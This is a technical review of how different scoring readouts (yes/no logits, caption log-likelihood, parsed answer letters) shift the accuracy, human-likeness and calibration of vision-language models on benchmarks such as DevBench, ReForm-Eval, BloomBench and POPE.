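| Winoground | Two captions for a picture | 50% | 342 | 45–55% |

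The numbers of choices are worked out from the published percentages. For example, 95.8% is 114 out of 119. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with DevBench, gives slightly different counts and criticises the benchmark for being so small, noting that the looking task covers only 28 different words. On the grammar task, a model has to score above about 35% to show with confidence that it isn't guessing.

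Only Winoground makes captions compete, so it's the only one of the four tasks where the language prior can affect a log-likelihood readout.

The human data also come from different kinds of measurement. For looking-while-listening, Tan and colleagues combined data from three earlier studies of children. A child who looks at the correct picture 70% of the time hasn't necessarily chosen the wrong one 30% of the time, since children also look around. The Winoground data are crowd workers' judgments from the original benchmark. The workers answered a yes-or-no question about one pairing at a time, as the model does in the next-token readout. Only the vocabulary and grammar tasks record people choosing directly among the same options as the model.

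### Two prompts and an abandoned third

The next-token readout used the yes-or-no matching question, and the log-likelihood readout scored the caption as a reply to "Describe this image". In the vocabulary task, the caption was just the test word.

Tan and colleagues first tried a simpler method, asking each model to rate the match from 0 to 100, but the models mostly returned 0 or 100. Such ratings are of little use for choosing among four pictures, because two pictures that both get 100 are tied, or for measuring human-likeness, which needs a graded score. The researchers therefore switched to reading the models' probabilities.

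Anyone who adds a generative model to DevBench has to choose the readout. The released code requires a method that returns a similarity score between an image and a text, but it doesn't specify how to construct that score.

### How far the accuracies moved

On visual vocabulary, the percentages for the two models translate into these counts:

| Model | Next-token readout | Log-likelihood readout | Net change |
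|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA | 114 of 119 (95.8%) | 55 of 119 (46.2%) | −59 |
| Kosmos-2 | 30 of 119 (25.2%) | 57 of 119 (47.9%) | +27 |

TinyLLaVA leads Kosmos-2 by 84 items with the next-token readout, but Kosmos-2 leads by two with the log-likelihood readout. The very large difference between the models disappears with the second readout, but a two-item lead is no evidence that Kosmos-2 is better.

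The changes within each model are too big to be noise. TinyLLaVA must have gone from right to wrong on at least 59 items. The evidence for Kosmos-2 would be weakest if the two readouts succeeded on entirely different items, so that it lost all 30 of its correct answers and gained 57 others. Even then, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Both models also did far better than guessing with at least one readout. Kosmos-2 picked the right picture almost half the time when scored by caption probabilities, but an evaluator who used only the next-token readout, based on yes-or-no questions, would have concluded that it knew none of the words.

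Across the five models and four tasks, the next-token readout was more accurate in 15 of the 20 comparisons. A split at least that uneven would turn up about 4% of the time in 20 independent coin tosses, but these comparisons aren't independent, because each model appears four times and a model that handles yes-or-no questions well will probably do so on every task. LLaVA-NeXT was also at or near chance on all four tasks with both readouts, so which readout scored higher for that model is close to random. The result is a reasonable description of these five models but weak evidence about generative models in general, and Kosmos-2 shows that log-likelihood scoring can be more accurate by a wide margin.

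### Measuring distance from people's choices

To measure human-likeness, DevBench turns a model's scores into a distribution over the options and compares it with the human distribution. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as the model puts less probability on options that people chose. For trial *i* and option *j*, let *h*<sub>ij</sub> be the share of people who chose the option, or the share of looking time it received, and let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be the model's score for it. The model's distribution is:

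$$q_{ij}(\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\beta s_{ik}}}$$

This is the softmax function with one extra number, β. It is called an exponent because it has the same effect as raising each softmax probability to the power β and rescaling them to add up to one. A high β makes the model's choices more decisive and a low β makes them more even. The benchmark uses the β that brings the model closest to people, with the same value for all *N* trials of a task:

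$$D^*=\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j h_{ij}\log\frac{h_{ij}}{q_{ij}(\beta)}$$

Suppose a task has two trials with two options each. People split 0.9 to 0.1 on the first trial and 0.8 to 0.2 on the second. The model gives the options scores of 2 and 1 on the first trial, which agrees with the majority, and 0.5 and 1 on the second, which doesn't.

| β | Model's split, trial 1 | Model's split, trial 2 | Mean divergence |
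|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.280 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.229 |
| 1 | 0.73 to 0.27 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.95 to 0.05 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.462 |

Raising β improves the fit on the first trial but worsens it on the second. The best compromise is about 0.84, which gives a divergence of 0.229. If the model's scores on the second trial had been swapped, the best β would have been about 2.4 and the divergence only 0.002.

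Fitting β makes readouts comparable even when their scores are on different scales. Differences between log-likelihoods can be much larger or smaller than differences between a "Yes" and a "No" logit, and the fitted β cancels any constant factor. It also corrects for the sharpening that instruction tuning may cause in a model's probabilities. If tuning doubled every margin, β would halve and the divergence would stay the same.

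However, the measure doesn't show whether the model was as confident as people were, because the model's confidence is fitted to the human data. The same β also has to be used for every trial, so if long sentences produce larger score differences than short ones in a log-likelihood readout, they have more influence on the fit.

### Why uninformative scores end at the same value

When β is zero, every option gets the same probability, whatever the model's scores. Any model can therefore do at least as well as a uniform guesser, provided the search for β includes zero. For *K* options, this limits the divergence to at most log *K* minus the average entropy of the human choices, a ceiling that depends only on the people and the task.

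LLaVA-NeXT had a divergence of 0.910 on the grammar task with both readouts. This match is not evidence that the readouts measured the same thing. If both sets of scores were uninformative, the fitted β would have moved towards zero in each case, making both sets of answer probabilities uniform and their divergences equal.

*EgoBabyVLM* uses the same measure, and its results show such ceilings clearly. A model trained on video from infants' head-mounted cameras scored close to chance on the grammar task and had a divergence of 0.911. On Winoground, nearly all the small models trained for the paper had a divergence of 0.258, although their accuracies ranged from about 48% to 56%. A uniform guesser would get 0.258 on Winoground if people split about 84 to 16 on every item, and 0.911 on the grammar task if about 89% of people chose one picture and the rest were spread evenly. Because 0.258 is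 the worst score on Winoground but would be a very good score on the grammar task, raw divergences shouldn't be compared or averaged across tasks.

A simple condition determines whether a model gets below the ceiling. The mean divergence is a convex function of β, which means that it has a single valley, and its slope at zero shows on which side the bottom lies. The best β is above zero only if:

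$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j h_{ij}s_{ij}>\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{1}{K}\sum_j s_{ij}$$

When β can't be negative, a model gets a lower divergence than a guesser only if the options people chose have higher scores, on average, than the options in general. This depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas accuracy depends only on their order. For example, if people split 0.9 to 0.1 on each of ten two-option trials, a model could agree with the majority by a margin of 1 on nine trials and disagree by a margin of 10 on the last. It would be 90% accurate, but the one large error would outweigh the nine small successes. The best nonnegative β would then be zero, which gives the model the same divergence as a guesser, 0.368.

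So high accuracy doesn't guarantee a low divergence. A few large errors of this kind might explain why SigLIP has high accuracy but a large divergence on the vocabulary task. Generative models could show the same pattern with log-likelihoods but not with yes-or-no margins, if only the log-likelihoods produce occasional extreme scores.

### Whether the exponent can be negative

Tan and colleagues' formula places no lower bound on β. A negative β reverses a model's preferences, so a model that always preferred the wrong picture could count as almost perfectly human-like. If the model in the two-trial example had scores of 1 and 2 on the first trial and 0.5 and 1 on the second, its preferences would be the opposite of most people's on both trials. With β limited to zero or more, its divergence would be 0.280, the ceiling. With negative values allowed, the best β would be about −2.4 and the divergence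 would be 0.002.

One result suggests that the fitting can't reverse a model's preferences. In *EgoBabyVLM*, a model called CVCL, trained on recordings from one child's head-mounted camera, was right on only 28.7% of the Winoground choices, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing its preferences should have brought it closer to people's choices, yet its divergence was 0.258, the same as for models at chance. Ties could also explain this result. A model that ignores word order gives both captions in a Winoground example equal scores. If ties count as errors, accuracy falls below 50% even when there is no preference to reverse.

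The vocabulary results raise a separate doubt about the fitting. *EgoBabyVLM* trained two models on captions completely shuffled among the pictures, so neither could learn what words meant. Both were at chance on visual vocabulary, with accuracies of 24.9% and 24.6%, but their divergences were 0.742 and 0.658, with almost no variation between training runs. A single ceiling can't produce both divergences. The search for β may have stopped in different places, or the two evaluations may have used different human data. Differences of less than about 0.1 on this task are therefore hard to interpret when the models are of different types.

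### How closely accuracy and human-likeness are linked

Accuracy and human-likeness are generally linked on DevBench because people usually choose the right picture, so a model has to be right fairly often to resemble them. A readout that leaves a model at chance will therefore usually make it look unlike people too, whatever the model has learned. Evidence that a next-token readout makes a model "more human-like" may only show that it makes the model more accurate.

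Accuracy and human-likeness are least closely linked where people's responses are least decisive. On looking-while-listening, *EgoBabyVLM* reports a divergence from children's looking of 0.032 for a version of LLaVA that got every item right, and 0.019 for a much smaller contrastive model that got 96.1% right. Children's looking is spread over both pictures, so once a model generally prefers the right one, perfect accuracy doesn't bring it closer to the children. To find out whether a readout affects human-likeness separately from accuracy, an evaluator would have to compare the model's responses on items it gets right with both readouts, or its errors on items it gets wrong with both.

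### Separating the readout from the prompt

The two readouts in DevBench differ in the request and in the text scored, as well as in how the evaluator calculates the score.

The log-likelihood of a one-token reply is the log probability of that token. Scoring the reply "Yes" after the matching question would therefore give log p("Yes"), which differs from the next-token margin only in how it treats "No" and other possible replies. The large changes in accuracy are more likely to come from the request and the text being scored than from the calculation itself. Tan and colleagues warn that a model may do badly because a prompt is unfamiliar.

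The results for both models fit this explanation. Kosmos-2 learned largely from web text and image captions, so scoring a caption suits it better than answering a question about one. TinyLLaVA learned to follow requests in the style of LLaVA, so it would normally begin its reply with something like "The image shows" rather than a bare test word such as "dog". The readout therefore compares very small probabilities, which may depend on how the model tends to begin a description of each picture as well as on what the picture shows.

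*EgoBabyVLM* provides some indirect support for this. It trained a contrastive model and a LLaVA-style generative model on the same image–caption data, then tested both on a new benchmark. The generative model scored 56.0% on single nouns such as "dog", against 77.5% for the contrastive model, but was slightly ahead on phrases such as "a red mug" (63.3% against 60.2%). Their averages on the sentence tasks were almost identical, at 64.2% and 64.1%. This pattern would be expected if a model trained on captions of about ten words is poor at assigning a probability to a bare noun, but contrastive training could also be better at teaching nouns.

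To test this directly, an evaluator could keep the scoring rule and change the prompt, starting TinyLLaVA's reply with "The image shows a" and then calculating the log probability of "dog". If accuracy rises from 46% to near 96%, the opening of the reply was the problem. If it stays low, the cause must be something about scoring descriptions. The next-token readout needs a similar check with several wordings of the question.

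Prompts alone can have effects of this size. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same Stanford group, tested prompts on a vocabulary task in which models write the letter of their answer. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 71.8% with the basic prompt. Its accuracy fell to 48.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and rose to 84.1% with a combination of changes that included a more forgiving parser. These scores, all from written answers, span 36 points, compared with TinyLLaVA's 50-point gap between readouts.

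### LLaVA-NeXT tested again

LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-v1.6, is the model that was at or near chance on all four tasks in 2024. Lin, Rust and colleagues ran the version built on the Mistral 7B language model through the same tasks in 2026, alongside CLIP:

| Task | LLaVA-v1.6 accuracy | CLIP accuracy | LLaVA-v1.6 divergence | CLIP divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking-while-listening | 100.0% | 98.7% | 0.032 | 0.026 |
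| Visual vocabulary | 95.8% | 95.8% | 0.191 | 0.201 |
| Test for Reception of Grammar | 65.4% | 46.2% | 0.538 | 0.733 |
| Winoground | 69.9% | 60.5% | 0.226 | 0.254 |

The model had seemed to be guessing, but it now matched or beat CLIP in accuracy on every task. Its divergence on the grammar task fell from 0.910 to 0.538. The model had no further training, so the 2024 results must have come from how the evaluators ran it. The chat format, image preparation and software version are all possible causes.

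Both readouts in the 2024 comparison put LLaVA-NeXT at chance, but they used the same images and software and may have been affected by the same mistake. Agreement between readouts is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only after the evaluator has shown that the setup works, for example by checking that the model can name a clearly visible object. The results for the other four models came from the same study, so they need the same check.

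The paper doesn't make entirely clear which readout produced the new figures. It describes the general DevBench method as comparing the cosine similarity of image and text representations, which a generative model like LLaVA doesn't provide ready-made. For the small LLaVA models trained for the study, it reports that the training prompt, "Describe this image.", exactly matches the evaluation prompt, which suggests a log-likelihood readout. If LLaVA-v1.6 was scored the same way, then caption likelihood can work very well for an instruction-tuned model, even on single words, and the setup may also have affected TinyLLaVA's 46.2%.

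### What later benchmarks chose

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, used part of DevBench. *Exploring Curriculum Learning for Vision-Language Tasks* (2024) describes an evaluation pipeline with three DevBench tasks, including visual vocabulary. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no evaluation task required a model to generate text. This let the organisers include masked language models, which learn to fill gaps in a text and can't easily write a reply. It also kept very small models from failing just because they couldn't follow an instruction.

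Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ChineseDevBench*, extended the comparison between models' and children's language development to Chinese. *EgoBabyVLM* addressed the shortage of test items with a new benchmark, Machine-DevBench, which has more than 3,700 trials with generated pictures and takes its words from the models' training text. All its tasks are two-way choices, so chance accuracy is 50%.

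Gemma 4's low scores on the sentence tasks look like another readout problem. It averaged 75.5%, compared with 96.8% for the much older LLaVA-v1.6, and scored 57.8% on sentences like "the lamp is taller than the candle". Yet Gemma 4 had been used to filter these same trials, and only those in which it judged that the pictures matched their captions and that the captions could be told apart were kept. A model that can approve an item should usually be able to solve it. This isn't proof, because the filtering and the testing may have used different sizes of Gemma 4, but it's a good reason to test the model with a second readout before concluding that it is worse at grammar than LLaVA-v1.6.

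*LEVANTE-bench* switched to a generate-and-parse readout. It covers six tasks, from vocabulary to mental rotation, and compares 22 models (19 of them open, including TinyLLaVA) with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The prompt labels the options with letters, and most models return a letter and a reason in a fixed format. The smallest models couldn't do this reliably and returned only a letter. In a trial with five models, the two formats gave similar average accuracies, 45.7% with the fixed format and 46.9% with the letter alone. Written answers also allow comparisons with commercial models, for which evaluators often can't obtain the probabilities needed for log-likelihood scoring.

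The benchmark runs each model at least ten times per item, shuffling the options between runs, and uses the share of runs in which the model chose each option as its distribution. No β is fitted, so the model's confidence doesn't depend on the human data. Shuffling reduces the effect of option-order preference, but ten runs are very few for estimating a distribution.

Suppose that 90% of children choose one option and 10% choose another. If a model picks the first option in nine of ten runs and the second in one, its divergence is zero. If it picks the first option in all ten, the estimated probability of the second is zero, which would make the divergence infinite. To prevent this, the researchers add 10<sup>−12</sup> to every proportion, which makes the divergence about 2.44. A model that guesses uniformly has a divergence of 0.368. Even a model whose true probabilities were exactly 0.9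 and 0.1 would choose the first option in all ten runs 35% of the time, and would then look far less human-like than the guesser. Adding a larger constant, or running the model more often, would reduce the penalty for never choosing the second option.

This affects how to interpret one of the main findings. On mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models came closest to children of lower ability, and larger models came closer to children of higher ability. Small models may make the same mistakes as those children, but a model that answers erratically will also choose most options at least once in ten runs and so avoid the penalty for zeros. DevBench found a similar pattern using a fitted β, which doesn't impose that penalty, so the zeros are unlikely to explain all of it. Reading the letters' probabilities from the open models would avoid the zeros and show how much of the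 pattern remains.

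## Vision-language benchmarks scored more than one way

Three studies compared the accuracy of different readouts on the same models and questions. In the 2023 study, most models scored higher with a log-likelihood readout than when they wrote the letter of an option. In a 2026 study of newer models, log-likelihood lowered every model's score, by 19 to 55 percentage points in English. Another 2026 study compared only next-token readouts. Switching from yes-or-no answers to letters lowered its smaller models' scores by 16 to 22 points on one benchmark but made almost no difference to the largest.

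### Written letters and option texts in 2023

*ReForm-Eval* (2023) converted 61 existing datasets into a common format, mostly multiple-choice questions, and tested 16 open models, most with about seven billion parameters. For the generate-and-parse method, the prompt listed lettered options and included one worked example that contained no information about the picture, and the evaluators looked for a letter in the reply. For the log-likelihood method, they scored the text of each option as an answer to the question, without correcting for length, and chose the most probable option. They ran each question several times with different instructions and averaged the results.

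Six of the eight task categories used both readouts. The percentages below are published accuracies for some of the models, averaged over those six categories. The name in brackets is the language model inside each system.

| Model | Written letter | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (FlanT5) | 66.9 | 63.5 |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5) | 65.2 | 62.9 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA (LLaMA 2) | 50.9 | 53.0 |
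| BLIVA (Vicuna) | 41.0 | 64.9 |
| LLaVA (Vicuna) | 36.5 | 55.5 |

BLIVA scores 26 points below the FlanT5 version of InstructBLIP when the models write the letter of their answer, but slightly above it when answers are scored by log-likelihood. The two versions of LLaVA also swap order between the two methods. In the published rankings, BLIVA's average rank was 8 with written letters and 2 with log-likelihood. The rank of 8 includes captioning and reading text in images, which had no log-likelihood version. On the six categories scored both ways, its average rank is 9.5 with written letters and 2.7 with log-likelihood.

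*ReForm-Eval* attributes the gaps to instruction following. To write an answer, a model must both understand the picture and follow a multiple-choice instruction, while log-likelihood scoring depends much less on its ability to follow the instruction. Log-likelihood scoring gave the higher accuracy in all but about a dozen of the 96 combinations of model and category. The exceptions support this explanation, because eight of them came from the two models built on FlanT5, which had already learned to follow a wide range of text instructions. One of the two, BLIP-2, had no instruction tuning with pictures, so its skill at answering with option letters must have come mostly from FlanT5.

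But the main problem was that models wrote the wrong letter, not that they wrote none. On questions from VQA v2, a dataset about everyday photographs, the worked example raised the share of BLIVA's replies that contained a letter from 99.8% to 100%. BLIVA still scored only 50.1% on that dataset with written letters, against 81.4% with log-likelihood. It must have been writing the letters of wrong options, which could happen if it matched letters to options poorly or favoured one letter.

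Part of the gap may also come from BLIVA's tuning data, which included VQA v2 questions with short answers, so scoring a short answer closely matched its training. This can't be the only cause, because BLIVA also gained 19 points on ScienceQA, which isn't among its listed tuning data.

The comparison changes more than the scoring method, since only the written-letter prompt shows the model all the options together. This matters most when the options are hard to tell apart. When the FlanT5 version of InstructBLIP had to pick the right caption for a photograph from four, it scored 98.3% with written letters and 50.0% with log-likelihood. When it had to judge whether a single caption matched, it scored 97.6% and 91.0%. So the model could match captions with pictures, and the log-likelihood readout failed mainly when there were several captions to choose from. *ReForm-Eval* suggests that a model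 misses small differences between options when it sees them separately. Another possible cause is the language prior, which doesn't cancel when different captions are scored against each other.

On ScienceQA, rewording the instruction changed a model's choice on individual questions much less often with log-likelihood scoring than with written letters, partly because written answers involved some random sampling. But the changes cancelled out less with log-likelihood, so the accuracy gap between the best and worst wording was larger, averaging 6.3 points compared with 5.4 for written letters.

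### Newer models in English and Arabic

In *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench*, Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in newer models. Their benchmark, BloomBench, has 7,747 four-option questions about web images, in English and Arabic. It sorts them by Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. A language model wrote the questions, and an audit of 969 found 15 errors.

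The generate-and-parse readout searches the reply for a letter using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and counts a reply without a valid letter as wrong. The log-likelihood readout uses the length-averaged score of each option's text, given the image and question. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | English, written letter | English, log-likelihood | Arabic, written letter | Arabic, log-likelihood |
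|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.4 | 42.1 | 77.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.9 | 65.4 | 79.2 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.6 | 60.9 | 72.9 | 40.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7 | 45.0 | 83.6 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.3 | 33.6 | 85.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 87.6 | 34.7 | 84.6 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.8 | 43.0 | 87.6 | 39.7 |

In English, Gemma 3 4B ranks last of the seven models when scored on the answer letter it writes, but second when scored by log-likelihood. Gemma 3 27B ranks second on written letters and last by log-likelihood. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, scored 82.4% in English on written letters, but the researchers couldn't obtain the probabilities needed to score it by log-likelihood.

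Abootorabi and colleagues call log-likelihood scoring the more principled method, because it uses the model's probabilities directly and doesn't depend on how the model formats its answer. They take the low scores as signs of deeper weaknesses. They infer from the size of the drops that Gemma 3 relies more on surface patterns and that the Qwen family is more consistent internally. They also suggest that larger size and heavier instruction tuning may make a model better at giving answers but make its probabilities less suitable for log-likelihood scoring.

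### Is log-likelihood scoring more principled?

Log-likelihood scoring avoids parsing errors, but both readouts use the model's probabilities. Abootorabi and colleagues used greedy decoding for the written answers, so any letter that starts a reply is also the model's most probable first token. The readouts therefore differ mainly in whether the model has to assign a high probability to a letter or to the wording of an option.

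Some log-likelihood scores are too low to be explained by missing knowledge. On the 2,948 English questions in the "Remember" category, which cover topics such as objects, colours and symbols, Gemma 3 27B scored 86% with written letters and 14% with log-likelihood. Random guessing would score about 25%. The readout must have systematically favoured wrong options to fall so far below chance on so many questions. Length averaging could cause this by favouring longer wrong answers that end in predictable words.

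The Arabic results also suggest that log-likelihood did not measure what the model knew. With log-likelihood, Gemma 3 27B scored ten points higher in Arabic than in English on the same questions, but it scored slightly lower in Arabic when it wrote the answer letter. The steady fall in accuracy with size among the three Gemma 3 models also appears only in English, and the largest model scored highest in Arabic.

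The conclusion about the Qwen family is based on one model. Qwen2.5-VL lost 21.5 points in English, but Qwen2-VL lost 43.3, slightly more than Gemma 3 12B.

Abootorabi and colleagues anticipate the objection that the scoring method causes the low results, and reply that the method has very different effects on different models. This doesn't rule out the objection, because how well a scoring method suits a model depends on the model's training, as the opposite results for TinyLLaVA and Kosmos-2 on DevBench suggest.

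Their own test in Spanish gives further reason for doubt. They translated 908 of the questions and gave them to Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

| Language | Written letter | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.2 | 67.1 |
| Spanish | 84.9 | 58.8 |
| Arabic | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Scores fell by 2.3 points from English to Spanish with written letters and by 8.3 points with log-likelihood. Abootorabi and colleagues accept that part of the Arabic gap is an artefact, which they attribute to Arabic needing more tokens per word. They still conclude that log-likelihood is the more sensitive diagnostic.

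The token count can't explain the artefact by itself. All four options are in the same language, so a penalty that applied equally to each wouldn't change their order. Splitting words into more pieces could still matter if the later pieces of a word are easy to predict, because those pieces would make up more of the average and reduce the weight of the tokens that distinguish the options.

The written-letter scores also reflect more than knowledge, because listing the options lets a model use clues in their wording. A language model generated the benchmark's questions and may have written the right answers in a recognisable style. BloomBench shows that the two readouts measure different things, but not that log-likelihood is closer to what a model knows. Rescoring the same options with the summed log-likelihood and the prior-corrected score would help show how much of the drop comes from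 length and the language prior.

### Four next-token readouts on the same questions

Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, compared four kinds of next-token readout and showed how much a score can change when every readout uses only one token. They didn't test whole-text likelihood and left free generation to future work, so their results can't settle the disagreement between the other two studies.

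The *bare* readout compares the logits of lowercase "yes" and "no" after the original question. The *spelling-variant* readout uses the same prompt but takes the highest logit for each answer across several forms, such as "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a leading space. The *lettered* readout adds "A. yes" and "B. no" to the prompt and compares the logits of "A" and "B". The *reversed* readout swaps the two options.

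Spelling variants can change the result even for a good model. On one question whose correct answer was "yes", Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave lowercase "no" a slightly higher logit than lowercase "yes", so the bare readout gave the wrong answer. With the variants included, "yes" scored higher, which matched the model's written answer, "Yes".

Most of the questions come from POPE, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't there. Each question asks whether a certain object is in the picture. The 500 questions here belong to its adversarial set, in which the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The other 104 are yes-or-no questions from ChartQA, a benchmark about charts. Accuracy in per cent was:

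| Test and model | Bare | Spelling variants | Lettered | Reversed | Lettered minus bare (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, SmolVLM-256M | 71.8 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 44.6 | −20.2 (−27.6 to −13.2) |
| POPE, SmolVLM-500M | 82.2 | 81.2 | 60.0 | 60.4 | −22.2 (−27.4 to −17.4) |
| POPE, TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 49.8 | −16.4 (−20.8 to −11.8) |
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 | +1.8 (−0.4 to +4.0) |
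| ChartQA, SmolVLM-256M | 48.1 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 48.1 | +6.7 (−6.9 to +19.2) |
| ChartQA, SmolVLM-500M | 52.9 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 49.0 | +1.9 (−15.2 to +17.5) |
| ChartQA, TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 56.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.9 | −3.8 (−13.6 to +5.9) |
| ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.2 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 70.2 | +1.9 (−4.8 to +8.7) |

On POPE, the gap between TinyLLaVA and Qwen is three points with the bare readout and 21 points with letters. The ChartQA results don't contradict this, because the three smaller models were close to guessing there with every readout, so using letters could lower their accuracy only slightly.

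The reversed readout helps explain why accuracy with letters was so low. A model that always picks the same letter answers "yes" to every question in one order and "no" in the other, so its two accuracies add up to 100%. For SmolVLM-256M they add up to 96%, and for Qwen to 173%. In an earlier set of runs, SmolVLM-256M changed its answer on 401 of the 500 questions when the options swapped places. The published accuracies imply that it got 41 of the other 99 right, which is no better than guessing. Its letter choices contained almost no information about the pictures, although the bare readout shows that it could answer many of the questions.

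The size of the drop also depends on which yes-or-no readout is the baseline. For SmolVLM-256M, a "Question/Answer" prompt combined with spelling variants scored 13.2 points above the original bare readout, while comparing only capitalised answers scored 10.2 points below it. For Qwen, every combination of prompt and spelling scored between 0.4 points below the baseline and 2.0 points above it.

The loss also differed between two runs of the same SmolVLM-256M checkpoint: 20.2 points in one and 14.4 in the other. The runs used different processors, numerical precision and image preprocessing. Preprocessing is the more likely cause of the difference, because changing the processor and precision didn't alter any of the model's answers in a separate check on 64 questions.

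### Paired transitions

A paired transition is a question whose answer turns from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when only the readout changes. Suppose that *R* questions turn from right to wrong and *W* from wrong to right, out of *N*. The change in accuracy and the share of questions that changed are:

$$\Delta=\frac{W-R}{N}\qquad\qquad d=\frac{W+R}{N}$$

If *W* and *R* are nearly equal, accuracy hardly changes, however many answers do. For example, in two POPE questions, SmolVLM-256M had to say whether one picture contained a toothbrush (it did) and whether another contained a couch (it did not). The bare readout gave "yes" a probability of about 1% or less both times, so the model was wrong about the toothbrush and right about the couch. With letters, "yes" got 99.8% for the toothbrush and 88% for the couch, which reversed both results but left accuracy on the pair at 50%.

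Zeng and colleagues found an extreme case of this on ChartQA. When they switched SmolVLM-500M from the bare to the lettered readout, 40 answers turned from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong. So 79 of the 104 questions changed, for a net gain of one question, or 1.0 percentage point. (Their accuracy table gives a gain of 1.9 points, or two questions. That figure must come from a different run or contain an error, because an odd number of changes can't produce an even net difference.)

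It helps to compare such counts with what two unrelated readouts would produce. If the accuracies are *a* and *b* and success with one readout says nothing about success with the other, the expected share of changed questions is:

$$d_{\text{unrelated}}=a(1-b)+b(1-a)$$

The last column of this table shows the formula's results. The POPE counts come from the earlier runs, whose accuracy differences are almost the same as those in the main table.

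| Test and model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions changed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, SmolVLM-256M | 221 | 121 | 342 of 500 | about 246 |
| POPE, TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 119 | 38 | 157 of 500 | about 198 |
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12 | 21 | 33 of 500 | about 120 |
| ChartQA, SmolVLM-500M | 39 | 40 | 79 of 104 | about 52 |

Qwen's two readouts mostly succeed on the same questions. TinyLLaVA's agree only slightly more than unrelated readouts would, and the SmolVLM models' disagree more than unrelated readouts would. This disagreement would happen if a model leaned towards "no" with one readout and "yes" with the other, because each readout would tend to be right where the other was wrong. The toothbrush and couch answers fit this pattern. If this explanation is correct, most of the 79 changes on ChartQA reflect opposite default answers rather than different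 knowledge about charts.

Transitions also determine how precisely a test can measure a difference between readouts. When the net difference is small, its standard error is roughly:

$$\text{SE}(\Delta)\approx\frac{\sqrt{W+R}}{N}$$

This gives √79/104, or 8.5 percentage points, for SmolVLM-500M on ChartQA, and 1.1 points for Qwen on POPE. The true difference for SmolVLM-500M on ChartQA could therefore easily be 15 points in either direction, so a one-point difference there is no evidence that the choice of readout doesn't matter for that model.

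### How the readout changes confidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Zeng and colleagues turned the two answer logits into probabilities that add up to one and used the larger as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into 15 bins and computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

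$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

| Model on POPE | Error, bare | Error, lettered |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.221 | 0.409 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.093 | 0.238 |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 0.061 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.065 | 0.050 |

TinyLLaVA's calibration error rose by only 0.023 even though its accuracy fell by 16.4 points, so its confidence must have fallen too. The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy can't be larger than the calibration error, so TinyLLaVA's average confidence was at least 76% with the bare readout and at most 74% with letters. SmolVLM-256M seems to have stayed confident while its accuracy fell. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 94% with the bare readout and 92% with letters, when only about half its answers were right.

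An evaluator could reduce overconfidence by shrinking all the margins by the same factor, as DevBench's fitted exponent does, but this wouldn't make the margins better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues measured that separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a larger margin than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the margins are uninformative. In the earlier runs, letters lowered the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.61 for SmolVLM-256M, from 0.70 to 0.68 for TinyLLaVA and from 0.79 to 0.78 for Qwen. SmolVLM-256M's lettered margins were therefore a poor guide to which answers to trust.

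Calibration error can measure the gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, or between its probability of "yes" and how often "yes" is the correct answer. In TinyLLaVA's earlier runs, letters raised the first error from 0.056 to 0.096 and the second from 0.047 to 0.134. The second may be more sensitive to a lean towards one answer, because in the first, too much confidence in "yes" and too little in "no" can cancel out when a bin contains both.

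### Right answers without the object

A high POPE score doesn't always mean that a model used the part of the picture the question was about, even if several readouts agree. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) blacked out the exact pixels of the object each question asked about. Qwen3-VL 8B answered "yes" to 99% of the questions about objects that were present, and to 94% after those objects were blacked out. Without any picture, all the models they tested fell to about chance. The models were therefore using the image, but the surrounding scene and the object's outline were often enough for a "yes".

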